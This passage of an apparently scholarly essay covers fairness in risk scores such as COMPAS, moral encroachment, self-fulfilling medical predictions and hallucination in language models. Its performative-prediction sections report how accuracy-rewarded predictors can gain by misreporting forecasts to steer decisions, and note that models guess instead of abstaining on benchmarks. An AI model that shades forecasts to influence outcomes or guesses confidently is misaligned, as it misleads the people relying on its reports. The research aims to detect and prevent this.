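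A critic could also make Long's complaint against a single threshold, under which two defendants who would both stay out of trouble face different chances of detention because they belong to different groups. Long's position has one advantage, since a court can see that two defendants have the same score but can't see which of them will stay out of trouble. But officials choosing a tool for a whole county can foresee how its errors will fall across groups, so they can't ignore the disparity just because nobody can identify its victims.

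According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Long also holds that thresholds should differ if errors harm one group more than another. Suppose a wrongful detention and a missed reoffender are equally bad in most cases, which makes the threshold 0.5. If people in one group usually lose their jobs when a court detains them, and this doubles the harm, their threshold should be 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67. This policy would probably narrow the racial gap in false positives, but its purpose would be to account for the greater harm of detention rather than to equalize the rates.

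Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, thinks the two sides in the COMPAS dispute were answering different questions. Whether a score is equally predictive for both races bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant. She considers equal predictiveness a poor measure of fairness, because fairness usually concerns how people treat each other. She pays more attention to the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In Broward County, the false positive rate was about 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and about half the false negative rate for white defendants. These ratios make it look as if someone had decided that detaining an innocent person mattered less when that person was Black.

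That appearance can mislead, because different base rates produce different ratios even when a court weighs the errors identically. Hellman therefore treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, for instance in the data, and not as unfair in itself. She prefers to remedy it by making predictions more accurate, which can reduce errors of both kinds, and she would let engineers use race to do so. If unstable housing predicts reoffending among white defendants but not Black ones, a model given defendants' race can ignore housing for Black defendants. How much race would help depends on the data, and in one study of Broward County defendants, including it did not improve how well a model ranked them by risk.

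Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further than Long and rejects all of eleven proposed standards except calibration within each group. In his example, each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the labels and predicts heads if the chance is above one half.

| | Room A | Room B |
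|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a chance of 0.75, 8 with 0.125 | 10 with a chance of 0.6, 10 with 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

Nobody could predict better than the algorithm, and it doesn't use the rooms as an input. Yet it makes more errors in room B, because the coins there are harder to predict. The base rates are equal, so this disparity doesn't come from the conflict that Chouldechova and Kleinberg's team identified. Hedden concludes that fairness doesn't require equal error rates, though unequal ones may still be evidence that something is wrong.

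Critics object that rooms have no history of injustice. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one reply accepts that the rejected standards aren't necessary for every automated system, but argues that they may be necessary for some in common use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Seth Lazar and Jake Stone's view that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve its predictions for that group without unreasonably harming predictions for others.

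A small change to Hedden's example supports Lazar and Stone. Suppose the light in room B is so poor that nobody can read the labels, and the algorithm gives everyone there a probability of 0.5. Its scores are still calibrated in both rooms, but people in room B get useless predictions. If someone could fix this by switching on a lamp and didn't, the people in room B could reasonably complain. Hedden's argument shows that equal error rates aren't always required, but calibration doesn't guarantee that developers have taken equal care over each group.

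Calibration also holds only for the groups that somebody has checked. ProPublica found that 61.2 per cent of men whom COMPAS rated high-risk reoffended, compared with 47.5 per cent of women, so the same rating meant a higher chance of reoffending for a man than for a woman. Lily Hu, also cited in the encyclopedia, points out that only perfect predictions would be calibrated for every group to which a person belongs. Deciding to check race and sex but not, say, height requires a view about which groups matter socially. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that calibration is necessary, because people don't think that a lack of it makes ordinary hiring decisions unfairly biased.

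Other philosophers look for standards that don't conflict. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes one called Spanning, which is weaker than calibration but keeps some of its useful properties. Unlike calibration, it is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases. This gives engineers more options, but someone still has to decide whether the weaker standard is enough for fairness.

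### Whether a new arrest measures crime

Every figure in the dispute is about arrests, but the judge wants to know about crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015. Many people who appear law-abiding in the data may therefore have committed crimes without being caught.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police arrest 30 of them in the first group and only 20 in the second because they patrol the first group's neighbourhood more heavily. A perfect predictor of arrest would flag 30 people in the first group and 20 in the second. Judged against arrest records, it would satisfy predictive parity and have no false positives or false negatives. It would still make the first group look 50% more dangerous than the second, and no comparison based on those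 records could reveal the problem.

Measuring arrests instead of crimes weakens both sides' evidence. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score that is equally calibrated across races for arrests would be unequally calibrated for crimes. The false positive rates would be unreliable too, because some people counted as false positives would have committed crimes without being arrested. The theorem still holds, since it applies to whatever outcome people choose to measure, but the difference in base rates that makes it relevant may be partly due to differences in policing. Chouldechova does not claim to know how large that part is.

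### What fairness requirements cost

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, made an early estimate of how much public safety would be lost if fairness does require more than calibration. Using the records of 3,377 Broward County defendants, they trained their own model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. They compared policies that would each detain 30 per cent of defendants. The safest policy, by their measure, applied one risk threshold to everyone. The table shows the results when they set separate thresholds for each race to meet a fairness requirement.

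| Requirement | Detained people whom the single threshold would have released | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Detain equal shares of each race | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detain equal shares of each race among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

However, the single threshold would have detained 32 per cent of Black defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, compared with 14 per cent of white ones. The estimates also depend on keeping the number of people detained fixed, so detaining a low-risk person means releasing a riskier one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that officials could instead offer released defendants services that reduce reoffending.

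Later evidence suggests that the loss of accuracy is often much smaller. Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani reported in 2021 on programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that could help only a limited number of people. They adjusted the selection so that the models found people in need at more equal rates across groups, with negligible loss of accuracy. In 2026, Singh and Castillo's simple models for Catalonia also narrowed the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy.

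These findings are compatible with the theorem, because an agency can reduce one disparity without meeting every standard at once. The loss depends on how much risk differs between the people whom a requirement moves into the selected group and those it moves out. If a programme gives ten places to people with a 0.48 probability of needing help instead of people with a probability of 0.52, it will reach 0.4 fewer people in need on average. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6, it will reach three fewer on average. The Broward County estimate and a finding of negligible loss are therefore both poor guides to other settings.

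A small average loss can also hide harm to particular people. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) identifies cases in which a requirement meant to increase fairness leaves certain subgroups significantly worse off. An engineer can make two groups' false negative rates equal by finding more sick people in the group with the higher rate or by missing more in the other, and both changes score the same if only the difference between the rates is measured. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a proposal to "level up" instead, for example by setting a minimum standard that a system must meet for every group.

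In the Broward County study, the fairness requirements changed the thresholds but not the predicted risks, so they reduced public safety without making the probabilities less accurate. This favours having engineers supply calibrated probabilities and officials decide what fairness requires. But officials can't make that decision well unless the engineers also report how errors are distributed across groups and what the recorded outcome leaves out.

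### When group membership is the evidence

Hedden describes another pair of rooms in which the coins have no labels. All anyone knows is that each coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of landing heads and each coin in room B a 0.3 chance. The only way to give calibrated predictions for both rooms is to base each person's prediction on their room. Hedden is inclined to say that fairness then permits this. Few people would object to this with rooms, but many would if the groups were races.

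Nearly all predictions about people depend on group statistics, so critics can't object simply to their use. COMPAS, for example, estimates a defendant's risk from what happened to other people with similar records and answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several narrower objections. Some philosophers would avoid judging people by their membership of certain groups. Others would require more detailed evidence, which amounts to using smaller groups. Benjamin Eidelson would allow generalisations about race or sex if the person judging also pays attention to how an individual's choices set her apart.

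In 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington when a woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Philosophers often discuss the incident, and Hedden mentions it too. Tamar Szabó Gendler used it in 2011 to describe a conflict for people who live in a racially unequal society. If they disregard facts such as the share of Black people at a club who work there, they ignore evidence. If they take notice of such facts, they form associations that distort their judgment of individuals unless they keep working to correct them. Gendler thinks either choice harms a person's knowledge, even if that person sincerely rejects racism.

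### Moral stakes and the evidence for a belief

Suppose nine in ten Black men at a club work there, and staff and guests dress alike. A visitor who knows only this sees a Black man by the door. The probability that he works there is 0.9, but it is less clear that she would be justified in believing that he does.

According to a view called moral encroachment, whether a belief is justified depends partly on what is morally at stake. Evidence that would justify a harmless belief may be too weak to justify one that would demean someone if it were false. This view extends Rudner's argument from action to belief, an extension Levi argued against. If the threshold formula applied to beliefs, and mistaking a guest for staff were 20 times as bad as mistaking a member of staff for a guest, the visitor would need a probability of at least 20/21, or about 0.95, to be justified in believing that someone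 was staff, and hers is only 0.9.

The kind of evidence seems to matter as well as the amount. A higher threshold can't be the whole explanation, because if 99 in 100 Black men at the club were staff, the visitor's evidence would meet it, but the one guest would have the same complaint. Conversely, many people would think it fine to take a man for a waiter because he was wearing a waiter's jacket, even if that inference were right only nine times in ten.

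Sarah Moss and Renée Jorgensen Bolinger offer explanations that fit this better. Moss argues that someone forming an opinion about a person often has a moral duty to keep in mind that he may be an exception to the statistics. While the visitor does so, she can't claim to know that he works at the club, however high the percentage is. Bolinger focuses on accepting a claim, which means treating it as settled when reasoning about what to do. She argues that people who rely on racial generalisations accept claims without enough justification, given the harm a mistake would do, and that these mistakes repeatedly affect members of the same group. A Black guest may meet the same assumption at every club he visits, whereas a guest with a white jacket can avoid it by wearing something else.

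Rima Basu also claims that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, whatever the believer does. She and Mark Schroeder imagine a man with a history of alcoholism, sober for months, who goes to a reception and drinks nothing, but a guest spills wine on his sleeve. His wife smells it when he comes home and concludes that he has been drinking. Her evidence is good, yet it seems natural for him to feel wronged and for her to apologise, even if she has said nothing.

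A person could accept moral encroachment without accepting that beliefs can wrong people, because a belief may lack justification without wronging anybody. Basu and Schroeder accept both. They argue that if the moral stakes raise the standard of evidence, the wife's belief may not have been justified after all, and people need not choose between respecting others and following the evidence. Gendler, by contrast, thinks avoiding bias can leave people knowing less. If Basu is right and the conflict Gendler describes is also real, a prediction could be accurate and well supported and still wrong the person it describes, even if nobody ever used it.

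### Objections to beliefs that wrong

One objection is that the visitor need not believe outright that the man is staff. She can simply think it 90 per cent probable, much as Jeffrey wanted scientists to do. Moss replies that moral considerations can bear on probabilities too. But if the evidence supports 0.9 and the visitor adopts 0.5 out of respect, her expected squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.25. She would also be misinforming herself, and she hardly seems to owe him that. Moss's duty to remember possible exceptions is easier to accept, because a probability of 0.9 already allows for them.

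Another objection is that the wrong lies in how people treat each other. Franklin's case supports this, since the woman gave him an order as well as forming a belief about him. By his account, all the club's attendants wore uniforms, so she had also overlooked obvious evidence. Georgi Gardiner has argued that many of the beliefs in this debate are faulty by ordinary standards of evidence. If so, moral encroachment isn't needed to explain what is wrong with them. Basu and Schroeder's example is harder to dismiss because the wife has good evidence and does nothing. But married people owe each other a trust that strangers don't, so her husband may not have the same complaint against a statistician who has never met him.

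It is also odd to think that people owe the truth less respect when it concerns some groups than others. Sickle-cell disease is more common among people of African descent, and a doctor who demanded extra evidence before taking this into account in judging her patients' risks could miss the disease. A defender of moral encroachment can answer that the stakes are different here, because a missed diagnosis would harm the patient. That can justify the doctor's decision to order a test, but as an account of belief, it implies that a doctor and an insurer with identical evidence could be justified in believing different things about the same patient. A general reluctance to believe unwelcome statistics about a disadvantaged group can also hurt that group, as it would have if nobody had been willing to conclude that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

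The case for moral limits on acting on group statistics is therefore much stronger than the case for limits on estimating probabilities from them. People who owe each other trust may wrong one another just by what they believe, but that would not show that an accurate probability about a stranger wrongs him before anyone states or acts on it.

### Tools that have no beliefs

A scoring formula such as COMPAS has no beliefs, so a defendant can't complain that it thinks badly of him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Linda Eggert's point that machines aren't bound by moral duties and can't appreciate the moral side of what they do. Basu's argument can still apply to a judge who reads a score of 8 and comes to believe that the defendant is dangerous, but not to the calculation that produced the score.

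A modest form of moral encroachment applies to AI outputs. Developers who label everyone above some score "high risk" are deciding how much evidence that label needs, and they should consider how the label will affect people who don't deserve it. They already have to do this to apply the threshold formula, and they can do it without settling whether moral stakes also affect how much evidence private beliefs need.

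Bolinger's concern about repeated mistakes applies more strongly to software than to the visitor at the club, because one tool may score everybody in a county. The encyclopedia describes an example from Kathleen Creel and Hellman in which a lending model rejects a woman named Jamila because a few other Jamilas in its training data defaulted. They don't think one arbitrary refusal is a moral problem, but it can become one if every lender uses the same model, or different models trained on the same data, because she then can't borrow anywhere.

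David Grant, whom the encyclopedia also discusses, identifies a related problem. People in poor neighbourhoods who would repay their loans or stay out of trouble often lack the recorded features that would distinguish them from their neighbours, so an accurate model cannot identify them. Better evidence about individuals would make the predictions more accurate and answer part of Moss's and Bolinger's complaint. But to get it, a court would have to collect more personal information about defendants before trial, and an innocent defendant might reasonably object to that too.

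## Predictions that change what they predict

A judge who detains a defendant because of a high COMPAS score may prevent the new arrest that the score predicted. The prediction then helps determine the outcome that would be used to check it. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this "performative prediction" in 2020, but the problem is much older. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself. A traffic forecast can likewise prevent the jam it predicts if drivers take another road, while other forecasts come true partly because people believe them.

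### Forecasts that come true once announced

Let *p* be the probability that a forecaster announces, and *f*(*p*) the probability of the event once people have responded to the announcement. A prediction is self-consistent if it comes true given that response, so that

*p* = *f*(*p*).

Three scholars answered Morgenstern by arguing that such a prediction exists whenever *f* is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the probability of the outcome jump. For a single event, the resulting probability can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1, so because *f* is continuous, the two must be equal for some forecast from 0 to 1.

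A forecast can be exactly right once announced and still be a terrible one to announce. Suppose a patient's chance of survival is 0.9 if doctors treat her and 0.1 if they don't, and they treat her only when the forecast is at least 0.5. A forecast of 0.9 leads them to treat her, which makes her chance 0.9, while a forecast of 0.1 leads them not to, which makes it 0.1. Both forecasts are exactly right, and they have the same expected Brier score, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the same expected log loss. One will probably save the patient and the other will probably leave her to die, but their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. An engineer could break the tie with a score that treats survival and death differently, but would first have to decide which forecast the score should favour.

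Sometimes no forecast can stay accurate once people act on it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70 per cent. For one type of patient, extra care cuts the risk from 90 to 20 per cent. A forecast of 90 per cent leads to extra care and turns out far too high, while a forecast of 20 per cent leads to no extra care and turns out far too low. If engineers kept retraining a model on the results, its forecasts would swing back and forth across the 70 per cent threshold.

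Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasters can always find accurate predictions efficiently, no matter how the predictions affect the outcomes, but adds that these predictions are often undesirable. Both can be true in the intensive care unit. Suppose the model gives five patients in every seven a 70 per cent risk of death and the other two a 71 per cent risk, and only those two get extra care. If 90 per cent of patients die without extra care and 20 per cent die with it, the average death rate is (5 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2)/7, or 70 per cent. The forecasts are then about right on average, but most of the patients go without care that would have helped them.

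### Accurate models that harm patients

Hospitals often adopt a model because it predicted well on past patients, and then check that it still predicts well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can pass both checks while harming patients.

In one hypothetical example, a medical centre wants to spare some patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and the centre stops treating patients with poor forecasts. These are the patients with fast-growing tumours, which are deadlier but also respond better to radiation. The centre therefore keeps treating people who gain nothing from radiotherapy and stops treating people who would benefit.

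Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without. Under the new policy, 20 fewer patients survive. But the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

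Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting with one treatment and one yes-or-no fact about each patient. They assume that doctors used to treat everyone or no one, that they now use the forecast to treat only some patients, and that the mix of patients stays the same. If doctors treat the patients with good forecasts and the treatment never does harm, the AUC can't fall, however well or badly the model predicted on past patients. In simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, and treatment effects did not have to be extreme for a harmful policy to raise it.

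A model's AUC can fall because patients are doing better. If a clinic starts giving a preventive drug to people at high risk of a heart attack, and the drug works, their outcomes become more like everyone else's and so harder to predict. Under the same assumptions, what a change in AUC means depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now.

| Whom doctors treat now | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
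|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good forecasts | Everyone | The model did harm | The model helped |
| Patients with good forecasts | No one | The model helped | The model did harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | The model helped | The model did harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | The model did harm | The model helped |

Calibration is more revealing. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted a 40 per cent chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20 per cent survive now that the model is in use. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both on past records and after deployment, either doctors treat everyone as before or their changes in treatment did not affect the outcome. A hospital that took lasting calibration as proof of success would therefore be keeping a model that has no effect on patients' outcomes.

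However, retraining can hide the evidence. If the centre updates the model with its new records, the model will give these patients a 20 per cent chance, which will be correct as long as nobody treats them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar danger with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses it to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10 per cent, patients who have had stem-cell transplants may stop getting it, and their recorded survival may worsen. Later improvements might make the machine worth using for them, but the hospital would have no records to show this.

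A hospital therefore has to compare what happens to patients with and without the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives randomly selected caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Whoever runs the trial has to decide which outcomes count, such as longer life or fewer side effects, while checking accuracy doesn't seem to require that decision. The team used no patient data, so their paper doesn't show how often hospitals have done this kind of harm. It does show that a model's accuracy after deployment is not evidence that it benefits patients. Yet they find that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus mostly on predictive performance.

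### Whether rewarding accuracy encourages influence

Nobody in the radiotherapy example was trying to raise the AUC. A stronger worry is that a training process that rewards accuracy will favour predictions that make the world easier to predict. Suppose treatment gives the patient in the first example a 0.8 chance of survival instead of 0.9. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.8 would each match her chance of survival once acted on, but their expected Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16 (lower is better), so the more accurate forecast leaves her untreated. In Hudson's intensive care unit, the best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 per cent, which is just low enough to prevent extra care. Its expected Brier score is 0.2² + 0.09 = 0.13, while every forecast that leads to extra care has an expected score above 0.41.

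Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that proper scores do not guarantee honesty when a forecast affects the outcome. For every strictly proper score, there are cases with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which a different forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability.

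For example, suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that depositors will rush to take their money out of a bank, and the true probability is

*f*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.25 × (*p* − 0.3).

The only forecast that matches the probability it produces is 0.3, which has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A forecast of 0.2 calms some depositors and lowers the true probability to 0.275. The forecast's error of 0.075 adds about 0.006 to the score, but the event is now more predictable, which lowers the score by about 0.011. The forecaster therefore gets a lower, and so better, score by understating the risk.

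A specially designed score can reduce the problem for yes-or-no events. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, if there is a limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes, such a score can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to self-consistency as desired. But the penalties become very uneven, and might be vastly larger for a small error near a probability of two thirds than for the same error near one half. With more than two possible outcomes, no proper score can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to self-consistency as desired.

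These proofs concern forecasts that get the best possible score, and ordinary training may not find them. If engineers repeatedly fit a model to the latest outcomes as though its forecasts had no effect on them, the forecasts tend to settle at a self-consistent value, which is not necessarily the most predictable one. For the patient with survival chances of 0.9 and 0.1, a model that starts with a forecast of 0.6 will settle at 0.9, and one that starts at 0.4 will settle at 0.1. Training this way doesn't reward the model for manipulation, but the patient's chance of survival then depends on where the model happened to start.

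*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether the training method affects whether a model learns to influence what it predicts. In its simple task, a model could make later outcomes easier to predict by making an inaccurate prediction now. Models trained in the ordinary way did not do this. Population-based training, which trains several models at once and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best, could produce models that did, even though accuracy was measured the same way.

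Hudson's 2024 preprint reports experiments in which small neural networks predicted the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision-maker. Hudson deliberately let the training take account of how each prediction would affect the decision. The networks became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, but less accurate about the eight actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. This training rewarded the networks for influencing the decision, and the experiments don't show that language model training does the same.

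Developers already reward language models for accurate forecasts of real events, sometimes using the Brier score (*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, 2025). *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that a model trained to research prediction-market questions became more accurate while searching less, and that its calibration error fell by 31 per cent. If such questions are already settled, the model's answers can't affect them, so the training doesn't reward influence. Hudson warns that a model trained only on past events might still start to exploit its influence once people act on its forecasts. Good results on settled questions don't show whether a model would do this.

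### Removing the influence or choosing it openly

The doctors in the first example need to know how the patient will do with and without treatment. If a model reports both 0.9 and 0.1, each forecast assumes a particular response from the doctors, and they can apply their own values to the choice. This restores much of the division of labour between predicting and deciding. But the engineers then need evidence of the treatment's effect, from randomised trials or from records that satisfy conditional ignorability.

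Forecasts for each action also create an incentive to misreport, because nobody can check the forecast for an action that the doctors reject. In the intensive care unit, the accurate forecasts are a 90 per cent risk of death without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. Given these forecasts, the unit would provide the care, and the expected Brier score would be 0.16. If the model falsely put the risk with extra care at 95 per cent, the unit would withhold it, and the expected score would improve to 0.09. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no score that treats all outcomes alike can remove this incentive when a single forecaster advises someone who always takes the action that looks best.

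Hudson avoids this result by using two models and scoring each by how much more accurate it is than the other. If an outcome becomes easier to predict, both models benefit equally, so neither gains an advantage. Suppose the true risk with extra care is 20 per cent, one model honestly reports 20, the other reports 95, and the unit relies on the lower forecast for each action. The unit gives the care, and the honest model gets the better expected Brier score, 0.16 against 0.72. In experiments, this method kept small networks from steering the decision-maker and reduced the steering in networks that had already learned to do it. The proof assumes that both models have the same information, and the decision-maker must describe the actions precisely. If "extra care" could mean several treatments, a forecast could still influence which one a patient gets.

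A simpler proposal is to warn users that the answer depends on what they do. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) recommends that predictors give a set of answers when a single answer would affect the outcome. A set containing 0.1 and 0.9 would alert the doctors to this, but without labels they wouldn't know which action leads to which result.

Developers could also score only forecasts that nobody acted on. A hospital could hide one in twenty forecasts, chosen at random, from its doctors and judge the model only by those. The model would get no reward for influencing the doctors, because the forecasts they see wouldn't count. Oesterheld and colleagues note that most earlier work on this problem in AI predictors tried to remove all of the predictors' influence on outcomes, for example by having them predict a world they can't affect.

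The hidden forecasts would describe what happens when doctors decide without the model. If they wouldn't normally treat the patient, the correct forecast is 0.1, and a doctor who takes that number as the patient's prospects will still leave her untreated. Hiding forecasts also withholds useful information from some doctors and leaves fewer cases to learn from. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* mentions the same drawback for the related idea of giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, find a general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

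If predictions will change outcomes anyway, developers could openly choose the ones that lead to better outcomes. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out that a loss function can reward favourable outcomes as well as accuracy. For the patient in the first example, this doesn't reduce accuracy, because 0.9 is both self-consistent and better for her than 0.1. In the intensive care unit, accuracy and welfare conflict. A patient gets extra care only if her forecast risk is above 70 per cent, but the care lowers her risk to 20 per cent, which makes the forecast false. Doctors who noticed this would have reason to stop trusting the forecasts. It would be more honest to recommend the care, or to report her risk with and without it.

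Somebody also has to choose the goal. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) shows that developers can use the same model to steer outcomes in different directions by changing only the rule that turns its estimates into decisions. Survival is an obvious goal for a single patient, but a hospital with too few ventilators has to decide whose survival to put first. If the hospital states its goal, patients and regulators can at least dispute it. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that such systems place new responsibilities on developers, regulators and the organisations that deploy them.

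### How often predictions have strong effects

A forecast of a hurricane's path doesn't affect that path, so a boat owner and a factory can act on the forecast in different ways without making it less accurate. But a forecast of how many people the hurricane will kill could change the death toll by persuading people to leave. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) draws a similar contrast between predictions in astronomy and predictions about society.

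Predictions that people see can have a large effect on the outcomes they predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the examples of house price estimates by the property company Zillow, which affect what houses sell for, and predictions of how severe an illness is, which affect treatment and so survival. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on these "performative" predictions, holds that they are common and occur whenever a prediction concerns people. This is too broad, because a researcher who predicts survey answers and shows the predictions to nobody does not affect the answers.

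How much this matters depends on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose that raising a forecast by 10 percentage points changes the true probability of a yes-or-no event by at most 0.2 points. Then, by a bound that Oesterheld and colleagues prove, the forecast with the best Brier score is within one percentage point of the true probability. The effect can be far larger when an institution ties an effective action to a forecast threshold. In the first example, raising the forecast from 0.49 to 0.5 raises the patient's chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.9. A developer can often ignore such effects when predicting the weather, but not when building a tool that decides who gets treatment.

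## Accuracy and acceptability in the answers of language models

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, engineers adjust the model to give a high probability to each next word in an enormous collection of writing. The usual loss function is log loss, so the model does best by giving every possible continuation its true probability. But someone who asks a chatbot a question rarely wants to know how such a text would usually continue, so engineers train the model further, partly by rewarding answers that people rate as good.

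### Predicting text, being right and winning approval

Suppose 60 per cent of web pages that discuss whether sugar makes children hyperactive say that it does. A perfect predictor of web text would answer yes 60 per cent of the time. Controlled trials have found no such effect, so the right answer is probably no. Parents who think they have seen this effect might still give their highest rating to a chatbot that agrees with them. An answer can therefore be wrong even if it matches what people write and pleases the people who rate it.

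Human ratings often favour true answers, because raters mark down the errors they notice. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which training on human ratings reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But raters can't reward an answer for being true if they don't recognise that it is, and developers have to decide whose ratings to use, just as they decide whose votes determine which comments count as toxic.

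A text predictor wouldn't be truthful even if its training text contained no errors. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that models that predict text well can be expected to hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, even under ideal conditions. Suppose the training text never mentions a certain woman's birthday. A good predictor has learned that a date follows the words "was born on", so it spreads its probability over 365 dates, and the date it produces will almost certainly be wrong.

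The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much is missing from the sample. Kalai and colleagues use this to show that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The model will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often.

Early evidence suggested that the later training harms calibration. In 2023, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that the pretrained model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. This is probably because pretraining uses log loss, which is a proper score, while the rewards in reinforcement learning often aren't. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, a model with a 0.6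 chance of being right gains nothing by expressing doubt.

Some loss of calibration about text is desirable, though. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. When asked for the unrecorded birthday, a good assistant says it doesn't know, even though most text would give a date. Users need another kind of calibration, where the answers the assistant chooses to give are right as often as the situation demands.

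### When to answer and when to abstain

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that makes this demand explicit. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −*t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a number that the instructions state. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above 0 exactly when *p* is above *t*. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*. This is the earlier threshold formula, with *t*/(1 − *t*) as the harm of a wrong answer and 1 as the loss from withholding a right one.

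| Confidence required (*t*) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 paper prints the middle penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3, and the 2026 version uses 3.)

Most tests of language models in effect set *t* to 0. The team examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could only help. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question, and more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

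In 2026 the team tried a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the results on SimpleQA when the models weren't told how wrong answers would be scored. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the scores in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and are accurate to within rounding.

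| Model | Right and wrong without the check | Right and wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% and 28% | 61% and 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% and 44% | 42% and 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% and 47% | 36% and 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% and 30% | 34% and 20% |

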